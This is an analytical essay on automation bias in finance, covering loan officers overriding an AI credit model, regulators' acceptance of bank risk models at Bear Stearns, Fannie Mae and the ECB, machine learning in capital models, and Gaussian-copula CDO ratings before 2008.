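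Chen and colleagues measure an officer's contribution as the actual profit on a loan minus the estimated profit under the AI's terms, divided by the amount the borrower drew. Profit is the present value of what the borrower pays, including anything recovered after a default, minus the amount lent. In their worked example, the AI recommended a credit limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8 per cent interest, and the officer allowed 200,000 yuan at 13.8 per cent. The borrower drew 100,000 yuan, and the company made 5,933 yuan. Since the AI's limit was half the officer's, they assume the borrower would have drawn half as much, for a profit of 3,491 yuan. The difference is 2,442 yuan, so the officer's contribution is 2.44 per cent of the amount drawn.

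The average contribution across all loans was much smaller, at 0.209 per cent, and officers reduced the estimated profit on about 43 per cent of loans. Officers did better when their notes contained information that is hard to put into a model, such as a family's willingness to help with repayments or the story behind a lawsuit. They did worse with borrowers from their own home province and when they were behind their colleagues in the number of loans approved. They also did worse when they asked for documents that the AI had already processed, which Chen and colleagues interpret as a sign of algorithm aversion.

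In July 2024, the company began evaluating officers on defaults as well as approvals. After that, some of the hard-to-model information added more to profits, and home-province ties did less harm. But signs of algorithm aversion were associated with larger losses than before. Officers with more reason to care about loan quality may have trusted their own judgment too much.

The average gain is less certain than these patterns. The estimate assumes that borrowers would have been just as likely to default under the AI's terms, but nobody observed what would have happened under those terms. The officers lent more than the AI recommended, at lower rates and for longer, and about six in ten of the loans went to applicants whom the AI would have rejected. Most of the measured gain came from larger loans. Lending more usually looks profitable on this measure if borrowers repay, and very few borrowers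 in the sample failed to repay what they had borrowed. Data from such a year can't show whether the officers used good judgement or took extra risk that has not yet caused losses. The data also exclude applications that the company turned down, because privacy rules prevent it from keeping them.

An earlier field experiment also suggests that discretion can help. As Chen and colleagues describe it, Costello, Down and Mehta let half of a group of firms that sell on credit depart further from an automated recommendation. The firms with this extra discretion had a larger reduction in credit risk.

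In these studies, people seem to improve on a model mainly when they know something the model leaves out, and much less when they reconsider the same data. A supervisor who learns that nobody verified the income of a tenth of the borrowers has a good reason to question the home-loan model's figure of 0.5 per cent. A feeling that the figure is low is a much weaker reason, and a supervisor with nothing else to go on might do better to defer.

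### One model, many users

A bank that adopts the most accurate model available is behaving reasonably. But if ten banks adopt the same model, they share its errors, and a mistake that one bank could absorb may be dangerous when all ten make it at once.

Suppose each of ten banks must judge whether house prices in a region are about to fall. Each bank's own analysts are right 80 per cent of the time, and a model that all ten can buy is right 90 per cent of the time. If the banks rely on their analysts, and the analysts' errors are independent, the chance that six or more banks are wrong together is about 0.6 per cent. If they all rely on the model, there is a 90 per cent chance that no bank is wrong and a 10 per cent chance that all ten are. Using the model therefore halves each bank's risk of error but makes it about sixteen times as likely that most of the banks are wrong together.

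Real analysts are not independent, because they read the same news, studied the same subjects and live through the same booms. The true difference is therefore smaller than in this example. Ten banks using ten different models could also share errors if the modellers all used records from the same good years.

In a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2019), Allen calls the problem "correlation by algorithm" and illustrates it with automated investment advice. If an algorithm underestimates the risk of an asset and steers many customers towards it, their purchases can push up the price and create a bubble. If the algorithm later advises them to sell, they may all sell at once and the price may drop suddenly. Other investors who bought with borrowed money may then have to sell other assets to reduce their debts, which spreads the losses to people who never used the algorithm.

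Something similar could happen with home loans, and it would make the model look better before it failed. If many banks use a model that underestimates defaults, they will lend more, which will help push up house prices. Rising prices keep defaults low, so the model's forecasts appear correct. The track record that seemed to justify deferring to the model would be partly a result of banks having deferred to it.

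Even without this effect, average accuracy is a poor guide to how a model will perform in rare crises. A model might work in every normal year but fail badly in a crisis that comes, on average, once in 25 years. It would be right in 96 per cent of years. If crises arrive at random, about two-thirds of ten-year test periods will contain none, and over those periods the model will look exactly as good as one that would survive a crisis. The capital formula's estimate for a one-in-a-thousand year is even harder to test, because nobody has enough records to check it directly.

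The cost of a rare failure can also outweigh the savings from all the normal years. If the model saves a bank €1 million in each of 24 normal years and costs it €50 million in one crisis year, the bank loses €26 million over the period. A manager who stays for five years will probably see only the savings. When many banks fail together, depositors, taxpayers and borrowers who can no longer get credit bear part of the loss, so even a bank that calculates its own losses correctly will underestimate the total cost.

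Human judgement wouldn't necessarily do better in a crisis. The child-protection studies and the Chinese loan data come from ordinary conditions, and bankers without models can be just as optimistic in a boom. The argument supports using a variety of methods and holding spare capital more than it supports frequent overrides. It also means that a supervisor should hold the home-loan model to a higher standard than the bank does. The bank can reasonably accept the model because it predicts defaults better than loan officers do. The supervisor also needs to know how many other banks rely on similar models or the same data, and whether the banking system could cope if all their estimates were too low in the same year.

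## Why did regulators accept the risk models of the firms they supervise?

Regulators let banks use their own models because the earlier rules were crude and because they believed banks understood their own risks better than an outsider could. That was a considered decision, so it is poor evidence of automation bias. It is harder to explain why supervisors left particular models alone after learning they were flawed. In two well-documented American cases, thin staffing, doubtful legal powers and political pressure explain this at least as much as misplaced trust in a computer. European inspection data show that supervisors correct banks' models, sometimes at great cost to the banks.

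### How models entered the rules

The first Basel agreement, in 1988, sorted loans into a few broad categories. A bank needed as much capital for a loan to a sound manufacturer as for a loan of the same size to a struggling one, so it had a reason to prefer the struggling manufacturer, which paid more interest. Meanwhile, large banks were building value-at-risk models to control their trading desks. In 1996 the Basel Committee amended the agreement to let banks use these models, with their supervisors' approval, to set their capital for trading losses.

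The Committee added a safety margin to the banks' figures. A bank had to calculate its value-at-risk at 99 per cent over ten trading days and hold roughly three times that amount in capital. The rules let banks convert a one-day figure to a ten-day figure by multiplying it by the square root of ten, so a portfolio with a one-day value-at-risk of €10 million had a ten-day figure of about €32 million and required about €95 million in capital.

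Supervisors also compared the one-day estimates with later results. Losses were expected to exceed the estimate on two or three of 250 trading days. If they did so on five or more, the multiplier rose above three, reaching four at ten days. The test is useful but weak. If losses exceed a model's estimate twice as often as they should, and the bad days are independent of each other, the model will still have four or fewer of them in about 44 per cent of years, and the bank's multiplier will stay at three.

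Basel II, which the Committee published in 2004, extended the idea to ordinary loans through the internal ratings-based approach. European banks began to use this approach in 2007. Beyer and Kund explain the reasoning in *Severity over quantity. Drivers of supervisory capital add-ons in internal ratings-based models*, a European Central Bank (ECB) working paper: each bank has a better view of the particular risks in its own portfolio, so dedicated models should measure them more accurately. But a loan model is much harder to test than a trading model, because it forecasts defaults over a whole year, so it produces far fewer results to check.

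The Committee therefore did not rely on the formula alone. Under the second pillar of Basel II, supervisors were to look for risks that the formula missed and, if necessary, make a bank hold more capital than the minimum. How far supervisors used that power matters in the case of Bear Stearns.

### What an inspector can check

The ECB has supervised the euro area's largest banks since 2014. According to Beyer and Kund, an inspection usually starts when a bank wants approval for a new model or a major change to an old one. The bank sends information for a first meeting, and specialists then review the model on the bank's premises. They grade each flaw from F1 (low severity) to F4 (very high). Once the ECB's Supervisory Board approves the findings, the bank must fix the flaws by a deadline. If serious flaws suggest that the model understates risk, the ECB can also restrict the model's use,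 for example by ordering the bank to multiply its default estimates by a fixed factor until it fixes the problem.

In the home-loan example, a factor of 1.4 would raise the bank's figure from 0.5 to 0.7 per cent and its capital requirement from €12.5 million to nearly €16 million. The supervisor would need only good grounds for thinking that 0.5 per cent was too low, and would not have to rebuild the model or know the correct figure.

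Inspectors can rerun calculations, read the code and compare a sample of loan files with the database, but they still have to take a good deal on trust. They see the model the bank submitted and may never hear about the others it tried. Leitner and Yilmaz, whose theoretical work Beyer and Kund cite, show that a bank may disclose only one of many possible models. Inspectors also depend on the bank's staff to have recorded borrowers' incomes correctly in the files outside the sample. They cannot confirm from any file that future borrowers will behave like past ones. Unless they come back, they must rely on the bank's word that it has fixed the problems they found.

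### The SEC and Bear Stearns

In the early 2000s, a European Union directive required large American investment banks, like other foreign groups, to show that a home regulator supervised the whole group, or face significant restrictions on their European business. No American regulator did so at the time. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities firms, offered the banks a voluntary programme. A firm that joined let the SEC oversee the entire group, and in return its brokerage business could calculate its capital with mathematical models instead of the SEC's standard rule. According to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008), firms joined because of the favourable capital treatment and the European directive. The SEC became the main supervisor of five groups: Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs,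 Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley.

The SEC admitted four of the five firms, including Bear Stearns in November 2005, before it had finished inspecting them. Its inspectors had found that Bear Stearns did not keep its internal auditors' working papers, and SEC staff agreed that the firm must fix this before joining. The SEC's Division of Trading and Markets, which ran the programme, later accepted the firm's assurance that it had done so and never checked. The rules also required outside auditors to review each firm's risk controls, but the division let the firms' internal auditors do this instead. The SEC did not conduct another firm-wide inspection of Bear Stearns before the firm collapsed.

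Bear Stearns dealt mainly in mortgage securities, but its checks on mortgage models were poor. In 2006 its model reviewers specialized in exotic derivatives. Albert Kyle, a finance professor hired by the Inspector General, concluded that the firm never completed the mortgage reviews it should have done before the subprime crisis began in February 2007. Its value-at-risk model also left out one of the main dangers, that investors might demand much higher returns on prime and near-prime mortgage securities without government backing.

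According to the SEC Office of Inspector General, Bear Stearns used value-at-risk more for reporting to regulators than for managing its own risk. Its traders apparently used different models from its risk managers, so the value-at-risk figures the SEC received described a different risk from the one the traders thought they were taking. An SEC official who relied on those figures was trusting a model that the firm's own traders may not have taken seriously.

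SEC staff knew about many of these problems. They had seen Bear Stearns's mortgage holdings grow for several years and exceed its internal limits. In 2005 they reviewed proposals to test the firm against shocks to the mortgage market, but Kyle found no documents showing that the firm ran these tests or discussed them with the SEC before 2007. In Kyle's opinion, the staff saw in a subsidiary's troubles in 2006 precisely the kinds of risk that became the subprime crisis less than a year later. They still did not press the firm to plan for a collapse of the subprime market or to hold fewer subprime loans.

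Meanwhile, the figures the programme required looked healthy. By its own account, Bear Stearns always had more than the minimum capital of 10 per cent of its risk-weighted assets (assets adjusted for how risky they are). It had to keep $5 billion in cash and easily sold securities, and it had $21 billion in early March 2008. The SEC tested whether a firm could survive for a year without unsecured loans, but assumed that it could always borrow against good collateral. Bear Stearns had doubts about this assumption, and by November 2006 it was planning for a 60-day crisis instead and trying to get lenders to commit in advance. In the week of 10 March 2008, lenders refused to lend to it even against high-quality securities, and by that Sunday it had agreed to sell itself to JPMorgan Chase.

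The SEC closed the programme that September. Its chairman, Christopher Cox, said the previous six months had shown "that voluntary regulation does not work" (American Banker, *SEC Ends Bank Program After Bear Stearns Report*).

The Inspector General did not claim that poor supervision caused Bear Stearns' collapse. Cox blamed a sudden loss of confidence, while a former director of the division blamed too little capital and too few limits on debt. The division also argued that the firm's planning for bad scenarios was in line with the rest of the industry's. That is probably true, but it doesn't show that the planning was adequate.

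The programme is often criticised for removing a limit on borrowing, but the later rise in Bear Stearns' assets to about 33 times its equity doesn't show that the old rule would have held the group's borrowing down. The old rule did include a limit of 15 to 1, but firms could choose a different test instead. The limit also compared the debts of the brokerage business, not the whole group, with a narrower measure of capital, so the two ratios aren't comparable.

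### Why the SEC did not press harder

Automation bias is at best a partial explanation, because SEC staff looked for other evidence and found plenty. They may still have given the reassuring capital ratio more weight than everything else they knew. Firms had to warn the SEC if they were likely to fall below certain capital limits. The Inspector General knew of one such case and thought the SEC had handled it reasonably. Bear Stearns never triggered a warning, and Kyle found no sign that staff pushed it to raise capital before March 2008. This thin evidence suggests that staff acted on worrying capital figures but not on their own observations alone.

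A legal constraint, or a belief in one, would produce the same pattern, because officials have something definite to enforce when a firm breaches a limit. Kyle thought the staff behaved as if they had no mandate to demand more capital while the ratio stayed above 10 per cent. Under the second pillar of Basel II, which the programme was supposed to follow, supervisors were meant to demand more capital when necessary. But firms joined the programme voluntarily, and the staff may have doubted how far they could push them.

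Lack of staff explains the unfinished inspections better than it explains the silence about known problems. The programme had about 25 people, with three monitors for each firm. In March 2007 Cox transferred inspections from one part of the SEC to another. The old inspectors then thought they were no longer responsible for their earlier findings, while the division that took over assumed they still were. This is a good example of the "responsibility vacuum" discussed earlier, although no model was involved.

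Industry influence is easier to see in the programme's design than in the staff's daily work. The firms wanted lower capital requirements, and the report notes that many people worried at the time that strict American rules were driving business abroad. But it does not describe any firm persuading an official to drop a question about a model.

### The stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy home loans from American lenders and keep them or guarantee them for other investors. In mid-2008 they held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of mortgage debt. Their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), set their risk-based capital using its own stress test, a calculation of how much a firm would lose in very bad conditions, rather than the firms' models. The case therefore shows what can go wrong with a model even when the regulator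 built it.

Congress ordered the test in 1992, and OFHEO put it into force in 2002. Each quarter, OFHEO had to test whether the firms could survive ten years of falling house prices and extreme interest rates. It used past loans to estimate how the chance of default depended on factors such as the loan's age, its size relative to the value of the house, and the likelihood that the house was now worth less than the debt. It then applied these estimates to the firms' current loans, assumed a harsh path for house prices, and calculated the resulting fees and losses. The firms had to hold enough capital to stay solvent throughout the ten years, plus 30 per cent for other risks.

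In a 2002 paper in the series *Fannie Mae Papers*, the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Jonathan Orszag and Peter Orszag concluded that if the firms met this standard, their risk of insolvency was "effectively zero". Both firms reported more than the required risk-based capital in all 24 quarters that the rule was in force. The government took control of them in September 2008, and they eventually received $187.5 billion from the US Treasury.

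Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, reconstructed the part of the test that covered 30-year fixed-rate loans, which were about three-quarters of the firms' business. At the end of 2007 the actual two-year default rate on these loans was about 2 per cent, and in 2008 it rose to 2.5 per cent. OFHEO's model estimated the rate at about 0.5 per cent in both years.

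The main reason was that OFHEO never re-estimated the model, which was based on loans made between 1979 and 1997. In data from before 2000, people who had borrowed more than 90 per cent of a home's value were about four times as likely to default as those who had borrowed less than 60 per cent. By the end of 2008, the ratio in recent data was sixteen. Re-estimating the model every quarter on the latest seven years of loans would have roughly halved its forecast errors after 2006.

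OFHEO did not add new variables either, such as credit scores, proof of income, local unemployment or county house prices. The unemployment and county price data improved the forecasts most. Credit scores and documentation hardly improved them, which is surprising given how much people have blamed the crisis on loans with little documentation.

The table gives the capital each version of the model would have required for these loans under OFHEO's own house-price assumptions. The legal minimum for guarantees was 0.45 per cent.

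| Version of the model | When its estimate passed 0.45% | Estimate when the government took control |
|---|---|---|
| OFHEO's original | Third quarter of 2008 | 0.51% |
| Re-estimated every quarter | Fourth quarter of 2007 | 1.70% |
| Re-estimated, with added variables | Near the end of 2007 | 3.70% |

The assumed path of house prices was also too mild. OFHEO copied it from what happened to prices in Texas and three neighbouring states between 1984 and 1993. In the test, prices rose by 2 per cent over the first ten quarters and then fell by 11 per cent from their peak, whereas the actual fall after 2006 was 18 per cent. Borrowers are most likely to default in the first few years of a loan, so the early rise protected new loans when they were most at risk. With the actual path of prices, the fullest version of the model would have shown a shortage of capital in the third quarter of 2006, two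 years before the rescue. It is not very fair to blame OFHEO for missing this, because nobody knew that path in 2006. The results in the table don't rely on this hindsight.

The test also covered only loans the firms already held. More than half of the loans that defaulted in 2008 were made in 2006 and 2007, so a test in 2005 would have shown little wrong even with the improved model. In 2002, Congress's audit office had advised against including future loans because any assumption about them would be speculative.

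Frame and colleagues think that law and politics kept OFHEO from updating the test. The 1992 law required a test specific enough for anyone to reproduce, so OFHEO published every equation and parameter. Any material change then required a cumbersome public procedure. Publication would also have let the two firms take on risks they knew the test captured poorly. The firms spent $172.4 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007, and Congress had to approve OFHEO's budget every year. After OFHEO investigated Fannie Mae's accounts, its initial 2005 budget required it to replace its director before receiving the money.

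This is plausible, but it does not fully explain why OFHEO went six years without re-estimating the model. OFHEO issued technical amendments in December 2006, so it was able to change parts of the rule. After accounting failures, it forced Fannie Mae to correct its accounts and made both firms hold extra capital, so it was willing to confront them. Lack of expertise is also a weak explanation for the failure to re-estimate, because OFHEO had built the model and could have run it again on newer loans. Perhaps the staff stopped questioning a test that showed ample capital every quarter. Frame and colleagues present no evidence about what the staff believed, so complacency and automation bias remain possible.

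Internal records would be the best evidence for deciding between these explanations. If OFHEO's staff privately re-estimated the model and saw the higher losses, the law or political pressure probably stopped them from using the result. If nobody re-estimated it, despite having the data and the time, that would suggest complacency. The SEC's records could show whether officials described the mortgage risk as acceptable because the model's figures were low, or as too high but beyond their power to change. The SEC removed many of the passages about models before it published the Inspector General's report. Evidence that managers refused requests for more specialists would support the staffing explanation, and evidence that staff were told to back down after a firm complained would support industry influence.

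Records can't fully explain why supervisors accepted a model, because people do not always know why they found a figure convincing. In an experiment, researchers could give supervisors the same file on a bank's mortgage holdings, but include a reassuring capital ratio for only half of them. If that half asked fewer questions, neither the law nor staffing could explain the difference.

### When supervisors do intervene

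ECB supervisors have often refused to accept a bank's figure. Beyer and Kund found 267 inspections between 2014 and 2020 that ended with a restriction on a bank's credit-risk model. Together, the restrictions forced banks to hold tens of billions of euros in extra capital. Over the same period, the ECB imposed only €44.3 million in sanctions.

To find out what determined the size of the restrictions, Beyer and Kund followed 50 banks over 24 quarters. (They left out one bank whose very large restrictions distorted the results, but the main finding held in a modified analysis that included it.) The number of minor flaws made no significant difference. Only the most severe flaws, graded F4, predicted larger restrictions. Severe flaws arose more often from the way banks handled their data than from other problems. An unverified income field in the home-loan database might be a flaw of this kind.

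It is encouraging that supervisors considered the severity of flaws and not just their number. However, severity here is measured by the inspectors' own grades, so the result shows only that the ECB's restrictions were consistent with its inspectors' judgement, not that the judgement was right.

The restrictions matched the banks' overall riskiness less well. Banks with more spare capital received larger restrictions relative to their assets, and banks with higher loan losses received smaller ones. Beyer and Kund suggest that banks with many defaults may have better models because they have more data on defaults. Supervisors may also have used their discretion somewhat inconsistently. Another possibility is that a bank appears well capitalised because its model understates risk, in which case a large restriction is justified. Beyer and Kund found that neither loan losses nor profitability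 changed the effect of severe flaws, but they do not report the same test for spare capital. In a stricter version of the analysis, the links with spare capital and loan losses were no longer statistically significant, though they warn against reading much into that because the data cover so few quarters. They conclude that supervisors could possibly take more account of risk when they set restrictions.

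These results show that supervisors do not always defer to banks' models, but not how often supervisors miss a serious flaw, because a model that wrongly passed inspection would not appear among the 267. The ECB had advantages that the SEC lacked. Its decisions were legally binding, and from 2016 it ran a special review of the largest models with help from outside consultants. Beyer and Kund link a shift in the size of the restrictions towards the end of 2016 to the first results of this review. This is consistent with supervisors challenging models more when they have the staff and legal power to do so, although the data can't show which of the two mattered more.

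### Machine learning in capital models

Allen argues that supervisors defer more readily to complex technology and that banks can exploit this by choosing models that are hard to explain. A bank that uses machine learning must select an algorithm and training data, label the data, and tune and test the model. At each stage, its staff can make choices that lower the estimated risk, and a supervisor who sees only the finished model may not notice them.

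Allen also doubts that such models suit the purpose. A machine-learning model finds patterns in large numbers of past cases, so it tends to give too little weight to rare events, which are what capital is meant to cover. Lenders have data on millions of credit-card accounts but on very few financial crises.

Allen would therefore bar machine learning from the models that set capital, but let banks use it for other purposes. The proposal builds on a 2012 speech by Andrew Haldane, then at the Bank of England, who argued that simple rules can work better than complicated ones when the future is very uncertain. Haldane wanted strict limits on how much banks' models could affect their capital requirements.

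The European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts detailed rules for banks in the European Union, was more permissive in a November 2021 discussion paper. It recognised that these models are complex and hard to explain, but it proposed principles for their use instead of a ban. It said banks should balance accuracy against explainability and simplify their models where possible. Allen replies that an explanation is useful for investigating a past decision, such as whether a lender discriminated against an applicant, but is little help in predicting how the whole model will behave in new conditions.

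The EBA kept to its principles in a follow-up report in August 2023. In July 2025 the ECB added a section on machine learning to its guide for banks' internal models, saying that it expects banks to be able to explain such models and justify their complexity. European supervisors thus allow machine learning under conditions rather than adopting Allen's ban.

Allen does not measure whether complexity makes supervisors defer, and if it does, automation bias is not the only possible explanation. Beyer and Kund cite theoretical work by Hakenes and Schnabel in which sophisticated banks take advantage of complexity. A regulator who cannot follow a bank's argument may approve it to avoid admitting that. Because such a regulator does not trust the model, a warning about automation bias would not help, but a rule that lets supervisors reject any model they do not understand might. The ECB could test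 Allen's claim by checking whether its inspectors restricted complex models less often than simple ones that proved equally inaccurate.

OFHEO's stress test complicates both positions. It was a conventional statistical model whose equations anyone could read, yet it failed badly, so Allen is probably right that explainability is not enough. But a ban on machine learning would not have prevented that failure, which came from old data and mild assumptions.

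### Supervisors' own AI tools

Supervisors have also begun to use AI in their own work. The ECB has a tool called Heimdall that reads the questionnaires banks submit about proposed board members and highlights answers that may need attention. Another, Athena, helps staff search and sort supervisory documents. These tools save reading time, but they could lead to omission errors, since a busy supervisor may read only the answers Heimdall highlights.

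There is little evidence on how staff use such tools. Authorities tend to publish descriptions of what the tools do, but data on how often staff accept a wrong result would be more useful. The experiment with Dutch civil servants described earlier is probably the closest substitute, though it involved predictions about teachers.

Even a simple ranking based on past inspections could mislead supervisors. Beyer and Kund recommend that supervisors concentrate their limited time on data handling, because that is where they found the most severe flaws. The advice is sensible, but if the ECB ranked models for inspection on that basis, inspectors would look less often for other kinds of flaw and would find fewer of them. The next ranking would then seem to confirm that those flaws were rare. To guard against this, the ECB could also inspect a few randomly chosen models from those ranked as safe.

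## Why did professional investors accept model-based credit ratings?

Unlike supervisors, who gain little from a bank's low risk estimate, professional investors can gain a good deal from a generous credit rating. It lets them earn more interest while still obeying rules meant to limit risk. Before 2007, some buyers of mortgage securities accepted ratings without examining how agencies produced them. However, the banks' modellers knew their models were poor, and one leading agency often gave better ratings than its model supported. Many people who worked with these securities also seem to have believed house prices would hold up.

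### How risky home loans became AAA securities

Suppose a bank buys $1 billion of home loans and sells them to a separate company that exists only to hold them. The company raises the money by selling securities, and pays the investors out of what the borrowers repay. The securities are divided into layers, called tranches, which take losses in a fixed order. The lowest tranche, of $40 million, takes the first losses. The $20 million tranche above it, rated BBB, loses money only once losses pass 4 per cent of the pool, and is worthless at 6 per cent. Other tranches absorb losses between 6 and 20 per cent, and the remaining $800 million is rated AAA.

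Brattle's *Economic Considerations in Litigation Against Credit Rating Agencies* (2012) explains that this protection is why a senior tranche can have a better rating than the average for its pool. If the company recovers half of each defaulted loan, 40 per cent of the borrowers would have to default before the AAA investors lost anything.

Banks then pooled BBB tranches from many such deals and divided the new pool into tranches too, creating a type of collateralised debt obligation (CDO). The lowest tranches of the CDO took the first losses, and the agencies rated most of the rest AAA, so a pool of BBB securities became mostly AAA securities.

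This works only if the BBB tranches fail at different times. Each depends on thousands of loans, so one borrower's illness or divorce hardly affects it. Losses pass 4 per cent when something hits borrowers everywhere, such as a fall in house prices. If every deal looks like the one above, losses of 3 per cent across the country leave all the BBB tranches in the CDO intact, but losses of 7 per cent make all of them worthless, along with the CDO's AAA tranche.

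### What the Gaussian copula assumed

To rate a CDO, an agency had to estimate how likely the securities in it were to default together. A copula is a formula that combines separate probabilities into a joint one. MacKenzie and Spears (2014) recount in *The Formula That Killed Wall Street* that actuaries had used copulas to price pensions for married couples, because the death of one spouse can raise the other's risk of dying. Around 2000 David Li, a modeller who had trained as an actuary, applied the idea to corporate defaults. Oldrich Vasicek had developed a simpler model of the same family between 1987 and 1991.

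In a common version, the model gives each borrower or security i a score:

Xᵢ = √ρ × M + √(1 − ρ) × Zᵢ

M stands for the state of the economy and is the same for everyone, while Zᵢ is the borrower's own luck. Both follow the normal distribution, the bell curve, which is why the copula is called Gaussian. A borrower with a default probability p defaults if the score falls below Φ⁻¹(p). When ρ is 0, defaults are independent. When ρ is 1, borrowers with the same p either all default or all survive. In a large pool of such borrowers, the chance that more than a share x of them default is

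1 − Φ( (√(1 − ρ) × Φ⁻¹(x) − Φ⁻¹(p)) / √ρ )

The Basel capital formula for home loans rests on the same equation.

The table applies it to a CDO made of many BBB securities, each with a 2 per cent chance of default and worth nothing if it defaults. The middle column assumes that the lower tranches absorb the first 25 per cent of losses.

| ρ | Chance that losses reach the AAA tranche | Largest tranche with at most a 0.1% chance of loss |
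|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0004% | 87% of the pool |
| 0.2 | 0.06% | 77% |
| 0.3 | 0.33% | 67% |
| 0.4 | 0.77% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 1.3% | 43% |

Raising ρ from 0.2 to 0.3 makes a loss more than five times as likely. It also reduces the amount the bank can sell as AAA by about $100 million on a $1 billion pool. If the securities all fail together, the AAA tranche has a 2 per cent chance of loss, the same as the BBB securities in the pool.

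The agencies had very little data for estimating the ρ of mortgage securities, so they relied largely on judgement. In 2001 Standard & Poor's (S&P) used a correlation of 0.3 for mortgage securities of the same kind, as it did for companies in the same industry. But two car makers can fare quite differently in a recession, much more so than two BBB tranches from similar mortgage deals.

*Independence Assumptions (Part 2)* (Shah and Steinhardt, 2024) points out that a Gaussian copula also understates how often extreme events coincide. With ρ at 0.3, if one security has a one-in-a-thousand bad result, the chance under the copula that a second does equally badly is only about 1.5 per cent, but in a housing crash it would be far higher.

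The assumptions about default rates were also weak. If ρ is 0.3 and each BBB security's chance of default is 10 per cent instead of 2 per cent, the chance of loss on the AAA tranche rises from 0.33 per cent to about 9.5 per cent. The agencies estimated default rates from past records, but the records for subprime loans (loans to borrowers with poor credit) began only in the 1990s and covered one mild recession and almost continuously rising house prices.

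### Testing the story of blind faith

After the crash, Wired (2009) reported that everybody from bond investors to regulators had adopted Li's formula. Discover's *The function that f**ked the world?* says that the managers who made the decisions lacked the mathematics to understand the models, and that the outputs were hard to check against common sense. This would be large-scale automation bias, although the article also says the banks were making too much money to stop.

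In a companion article, *A device for being able to book P&L* (2014), MacKenzie and Spears tested the story against 114 interviews with people in the industry, 29 of them with modellers. They interviewed eight of the modellers before the crisis, so hindsight could not have influenced those answers. Five of the eight gave an opinion of the Gaussian copula, and four of them were critical, including two who had made important contributions to it. The fifth came closest to defending it, but admitted that it underestimated extreme events.

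They had good reason to doubt the model. If it were right, one value of ρ would explain the prices of all a CDO's tranches, since the tranches all depend on the same pool. But modellers always had to use a higher value for the safest tranche than for the middle ones.

Banks kept using the model largely because of how they calculated profits and bonuses. Suppose a trader sells a ten-year CDO contract for $100 million when the bank's model values it at $95 million. If the bank's accountants accept the valuation, the bank can record the $5 million as profit on the first day, and the trader can receive a bonus on it that year. Otherwise the bank might record only $500,000 a year, and the trader would probably have left before most of the profit appeared. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, auditors became stricter about such early profits. They wanted valuations based on observable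 market prices, but in practice they accepted valuations from the model that everyone else used.

A modeller with a better model would therefore have struggled to use it. The bank's risk controllers used the standard model to judge whether a trader had offset the risks of a deal, so a trader who offset them correctly using a better model could appear to have made a mistake. A monthly service also compared the banks' valuations of the same hypothetical CDOs, and a bank with an unusual valuation could face awkward questions. J.P. Morgan's modellers invented the version that became standard, but the bank adopted it only a year later, because everyone else was already using it.

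People used the model knowing its faults, and they made money from its results. This is not deference as defined earlier, because the modellers had examined the model and found it inadequate. It isn't quite fraud either, because a shared model, even a bad one, helped traders predict what others would pay.

There is some evidence of naive trust in models elsewhere. In May 2005, S&P cut the ratings of General Motors and Ford to below investment grade, and hedge funds that had made a popular CDO trade lost heavily. A banker told the *Financial Times* that people had thought the models "almost infallible". One of MacKenzie and Spears's interviewees disagreed, saying that nobody was stupid enough to think the trade was safe if other things changed. They may both have been right about different colleagues.

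These modellers mostly worked on CDOs made of company debt, which lost large sums but did not threaten the banks' survival. The catastrophic losses came from CDOs made of mortgage securities: $34 billion at Citigroup, $33 billion at the insurer AIG, $26 billion at Merrill Lynch and $22 billion at the Swiss bank UBS. Other departments often handled these CDOs and did less modelling of their own. When MacKenzie asked a senior figure at a firm that managed such CDOs which correlation model it had used, he found that it had used none.

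That comes much closer to unexamined deference, as does the agencies' division of work, in which one group rated the mortgage securities and another used those ratings as inputs for rating the CDO. The earlier buyers of BBB mortgage tranches had usually studied the loans carefully. CDO managers bought so many of these tranches that they displaced the investors most likely to check the ratings, though no one had persuaded those investors that the ratings were right.

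Others relied on the ratings deliberately. S&P let anyone download its CDO software, so a bank could test a planned deal. Two interviewees had used optimisation programs to find the highest-yielding securities that would still produce a large enough AAA tranche. Such securities are usually the ones investors consider riskiest, so the programs were in effect searching for risks that the agency's model missed. MacKenzie and Spears blame the crisis on people like these, who understood the model very well, rather than on gullible ones. But the deals also needed buyers, and the interviews give much less evidence about how those investors thought.

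### Ratings more generous than the model

At least one leading rating agency did not simply trust its model. Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, compared ratings with model results for 916 CDOs and found that the agency often allowed a larger AAA tranche than its main model supported. The increases tended to be largest where the model allowed the smallest AAA tranche, and the obvious explanations did not account for these increases.

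These adjustments overrode the agency's model. Analysts can have good reasons to do this, such as knowing that a CDO's manager is unusually skilled. But if the adjustments had been justified, the CDOs with large ones should have held up about as well as the others. Instead, they later suffered more severe downgrades. The agency would have done better to follow its model, even though the model was poor.

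The pattern fits an agency that wanted to please the banks that paid it, but it doesn't prove that the agency acted cynically. An analyst used to seeing AAA tranches of a certain size may sincerely think a model is too harsh when it allows only a much smaller one. Either way, investors were relying less on a computer's answer than they may have thought. An investor who carefully checked the agency's published model would still have missed the adjustment.

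### Did the people who made these securities foresee the crash?

If people who worked in securitisation knew that a crash was coming, we would expect them to have protected their own money. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) used public records to compare the home purchases and sales of 400 mid-level securitisation managers with those of 400 analysts who covered large companies outside homebuilding and 400 lawyers outside property law. The managers worked for issuers and investors, and were chosen mainly from the guest list of the industry's largest conference in 2006.

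A manager who expected a crash might have sold a home in 2004–2006, or at least avoided buying a second or more expensive one. The securitisation managers were no more likely to sell than the analysts or lawyers. In 2005 they made about 12 purchases of second or more expensive homes per 100 homeowners, compared with 7 among the analysts and 8 among the lawyers. The difference from the analysts was statistically significant after adjusting for age and owning several homes, but the difference from the lawyers was not. The gap between managers and analysts was wider in southern California, where prices rose and fell more sharply than in New York.

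Cheng and colleagues also compared what each person earned from trading homes between 2000 and 2010 with what they would have earned by keeping the homes they started with. The managers did worse than the analysts by 2.7 percentage points, and the managers who worked for issuers did worst. Trading cost the managers who worked for investors about 1.6 per cent on average, close to the roughly 2 per cent it cost the analysts and lawyers, so these managers showed about as much foresight as the other two groups.

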